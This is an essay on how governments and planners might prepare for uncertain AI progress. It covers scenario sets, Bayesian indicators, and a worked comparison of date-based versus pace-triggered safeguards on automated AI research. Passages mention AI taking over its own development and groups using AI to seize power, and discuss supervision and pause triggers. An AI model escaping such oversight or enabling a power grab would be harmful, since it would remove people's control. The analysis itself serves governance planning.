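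The philosopher Dan Williams also leans towards scepticism, but in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) he concedes that no sceptical argument he knows of is decisive. He thinks these arguments show, at most, that change will be slower and smaller than enthusiasts expect, not that it will go in a different direction.

One of his general reasons for doubt is that extraordinary events rarely happen. This justifies starting from a low probability, but evidence should still change it. Suppose someone began the year giving imminent superintelligence a 2% chance, and judges the evidence of 2026 to be ten times as likely if it is coming as if it isn't. Their estimate should now be about 17%. That is still sceptical, but few governments would ignore a 17% chance of the largest change in history.

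### What cannot wait for AI's help

MacAskill and Moorhouse think people can prepare without knowing in detail what will happen. Nobody in 1925 could have listed the problems that a century of new technology would bring. They ask instead which problems people can leave until much better AI can help.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some problems besides alignment need work now, because they will arrive before AI can solve them or because the chance to solve them will have passed by then. A common view is that only alignment needs work now, since a badly misaligned superintelligence would take over and make all other work irrelevant, while people could ask an aligned one to solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. For example, there is little point in paying people to search for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better.

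| Problem | Can it wait? |
|---|---|
| Finding new drugs by hand | Largely, because AI will soon overtake the early work |
| Nanotechnology | Mostly, since it probably comes late, though a few people should build up expertise |
| AI that misleads the public | No, it may arrive before AI that can help govern it |
| A small group using AI to seize power | No, because the group would then control any later superintelligence |
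| Rules for space and autonomous weapons | No, countries are setting precedents now, and the last major space treaty has lasted nearly 60 years |
| Officials who can use the best AI | No, because changing procurement rules and training staff takes time |
| An agreement between the US and China to share the benefits | No, because it is only attractive while neither knows who will win |

The last row depends on attitudes to risk. A country with a 20% chance of controlling everything should prefer a guaranteed 20%, since the first fifth of the world's resources is worth more to it than the last. Once a country has won, it no longer has a reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it would be very hard to make a promise to share credible.

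This approach relies on the expected order of events and hardly at all on their dates. That order could still be wrong. If AI that helps people check facts arrives before AI that misleads them, some of the early work will have been unnecessary. But the order is often easier to judge than the dates. For example, AI could probably help powerful people seize control before it could seize control on its own, since those people already have money, staff and authority.

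They also compare preparation to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the house is on fire. A measure that costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million of harm in an intelligence explosion is worth paying for if the chance of an explosion is above 2%. People who distrust every published probability may still agree that the chance is above 2%.

They also suggest that speeding up algorithmic progress now could make a later intelligence explosion gentler, because fewer software improvements would remain to be found. This proposal is less robust, because if the limits of software are very far away, it would mostly make the explosion start sooner.

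### Scenarios in place of probabilities

Planners who don't trust probabilities often write several scenarios instead and check how a policy would do in each. In *Advanced AI* (2025), Özcan, Juijn and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote five scenarios with two endings each.

The scenarios differ in whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly or progress levels off, and in whether a single organisation dominates or many compete. In Plateau, AI remains useful but narrow. In Big AI, a few companies control capable agents that still need human oversight. In Take-off, AI takes over its own development.

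The researchers reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Each question has a definition that people can check. Automated AI research, for example, means that AI can make the entire research process at least three times as fast. The questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team threw out the inconsistent, implausible and irrelevant ones and grouped the rest.

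Ruling out a combination as implausible is itself a forecast. For example, the team assumed that the US and China would not enter an all-out AI race unless AI could automate research. It also left out futures with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, because it thought policymakers would learn more from the misuse cases, not because such futures are unlikely. So the share of scenarios that contain a disaster doesn't show how likely the disaster is.

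Some scenarios already fit events better than others. In the Plateau scenario of the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, models still fail at basic reasoning in 2026 and progress is flattening by the end of the year. In Take-off, AI has doubled the pace of algorithmic work at leading US companies by mid-2026, although overall innovation is only 1.5 times as fast because experiments need chips. METR's estimate for Anthropic is much closer to Take-off, but this doesn't confirm the scenario's later events, in which AI does nearly all the research by the summer of 2028. Slow progress in 2027 would not rule out fast progress later, either. In one of Plateau's endings, a last, very large training run succeeds after everyone has begun to lose interest.

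The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) combines six uncertainties into five scenarios, in which AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. It leaves out any action by the British government so that officials can test their own policies against each scenario. The office gives no probabilities because it argues that more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. That seems too strong, since METR's data made an imminent plateau less likely. Without probabilities, a department also cannot tell whether to spend as much on preparing for a slowdown as for a takeoff.

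### Indicators

A good indicator is much more likely to appear in one scenario than in the others. Suppose a planner considers a fast, a slow and a stalled case equally likely, and puts the chance of seeing AI progress double its pace at 80%, 40% and 5% respectively. After seeing it, the planner should give the three cases probabilities of 64%, 32% and 4%. Now suppose the planner starts again from equal confidence, but the chances of seeing AI write most of a company's code are 95%, 90% and 85%. Seeing that would change the probabilities to 35%, 33% and 31%, so the planner would learn almost nothing. These numbers are invented, but they show why the often-quoted figures on AI-written code are a poor guide to takeoff.

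MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the labour of machine learning researchers. Otherwise each small advance may look too modest to act on. Narayanan would watch mainly for a closed loop, in which AI improves AI with no people involved. He considers this a better target for regulation than how much computing power a company uses. AI could do half the work long before the loop closes, so a government that watched only for a closed loop would act later than one that used the halfway point.

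### A plan tested against three cases

Suppose a government wants strict safeguards on automated AI research, including outside supervision and limits on what AI may do unsupervised. The safeguards could start on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2028, or when AI progress at a company reaches three times its earlier pace. Assume that outsiders need four months to measure the pace, about as long as METR took to review Anthropic's July models. The cases below are invented.

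| Case | Safeguards tied to measured pace | Safeguards from 1 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast: pace reaches 3 in April 2027, then doubles every three months | Four months late, after 20 months' worth of progress at the old pace | Nine months late, after about seven and a half years' worth |
| Slow: pace reaches 3 in January 2030, then doubles every two years | Four months late, after 13 months' worth | Two years early |
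| Stalled: pace never reaches 3 | Never start | Start anyway and cost money indefinitely |

Tying safeguards to the pace of AI progress works much better in the fast case and avoids needless burdens in the stalled one. In the slow case, a cautious government might prefer to have them in place two years early.

Measuring faster would improve the plan a great deal. In the fast case, if outsiders needed one month instead of four, only about three months' worth of progress would happen before the safeguards began. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 would start the safeguards 14 months sooner in the slow case but less than eight weeks sooner in the fast one, where time is shortest.

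The plan also needs a trustworthy measurement. METR's range for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3, reaches the threshold. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that the report with Anthropic's redactions came out shortly before the company was due to sell shares at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic may benefit from a high figure then, because investors like fast progress. But if a figure of 3 triggered costly rules, it would have a reason to report 2.9. A regulator would therefore need to see the unredacted data. It could also make the safeguards start automatically unless the company shows that its pace is below the threshold.

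In the stalled case, the plan has a different weakness, because AI can be dangerous without improving quickly. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and it expects major changes even if AI never gets better than it was this spring. A government would need a separate trigger based on what AI can do, and a rule for ending the safeguards. Anthropic similarly says that a plan for a pause has to specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

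In the fast case, starting on time is not enough if nobody knows which safeguards work. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. If he is right, measurements showing a fast pace would have to trigger a slowdown as well as closer supervision.

### Planning for 2027 and for later

Mowshowitz also considers a plan bad if it assumes that nothing decisive can happen in 2027, because superintelligence that year is a realistic possibility. He says the same of a plan that assumes everything will be decided in 2027 and has no fallback if things take longer.

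For example, a charity that spreads its budget evenly over the ten years from 2027 spends only a tenth in the first year. One that spends everything in 2027 has nothing left for 2028. A charity that spends half of its remaining budget each year spends half the total in 2027 and still has an eighth left at the start of 2030. This plan is tolerable in both cases, though not the best for either.

Narayanan notes that people who expect AI to replace them soon may try to get rich as quickly as possible. If AI instead makes skilled people more productive, those who did so will have wasted what he considers perhaps the best time in history to build skills.

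### Unpredictability as an excuse

Waiting for better evidence works only if AI progress is slow enough for people to react once the evidence is clear. Some say governments should wait because nobody knows what will happen, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that by the time anyone is certain of an intelligence explosion, it will be too late to prepare.

Others go from "nobody can rule out a catastrophe" to treating one as likely. The computer scientist Cal Newport objects to how AI companies talk about superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he says that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and calls recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch", because it lets people say that AI itself will work out the missing steps.

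Newport is right that not knowing how something would work is not evidence that it will happen. But his complaint applies less well to people who try to measure the loop and publish estimates that others can criticize. He is also making a forecast when he claims that superintelligence needs many more key innovations and that scaling language models won't be nearly enough. Two months after he made that claim, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is a reason to be less confident about what such models cannot do, though it doesn't show that superintelligence is near.

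When someone calls the period after 2028 unpredictable, one way to tell whether they mean it or are making an excuse is to ask what evidence would change their mind. If they can't name any, they aren't really reasoning from the uncertainty. Mowshowitz, for example, would be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down, and Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even when AI does every task.
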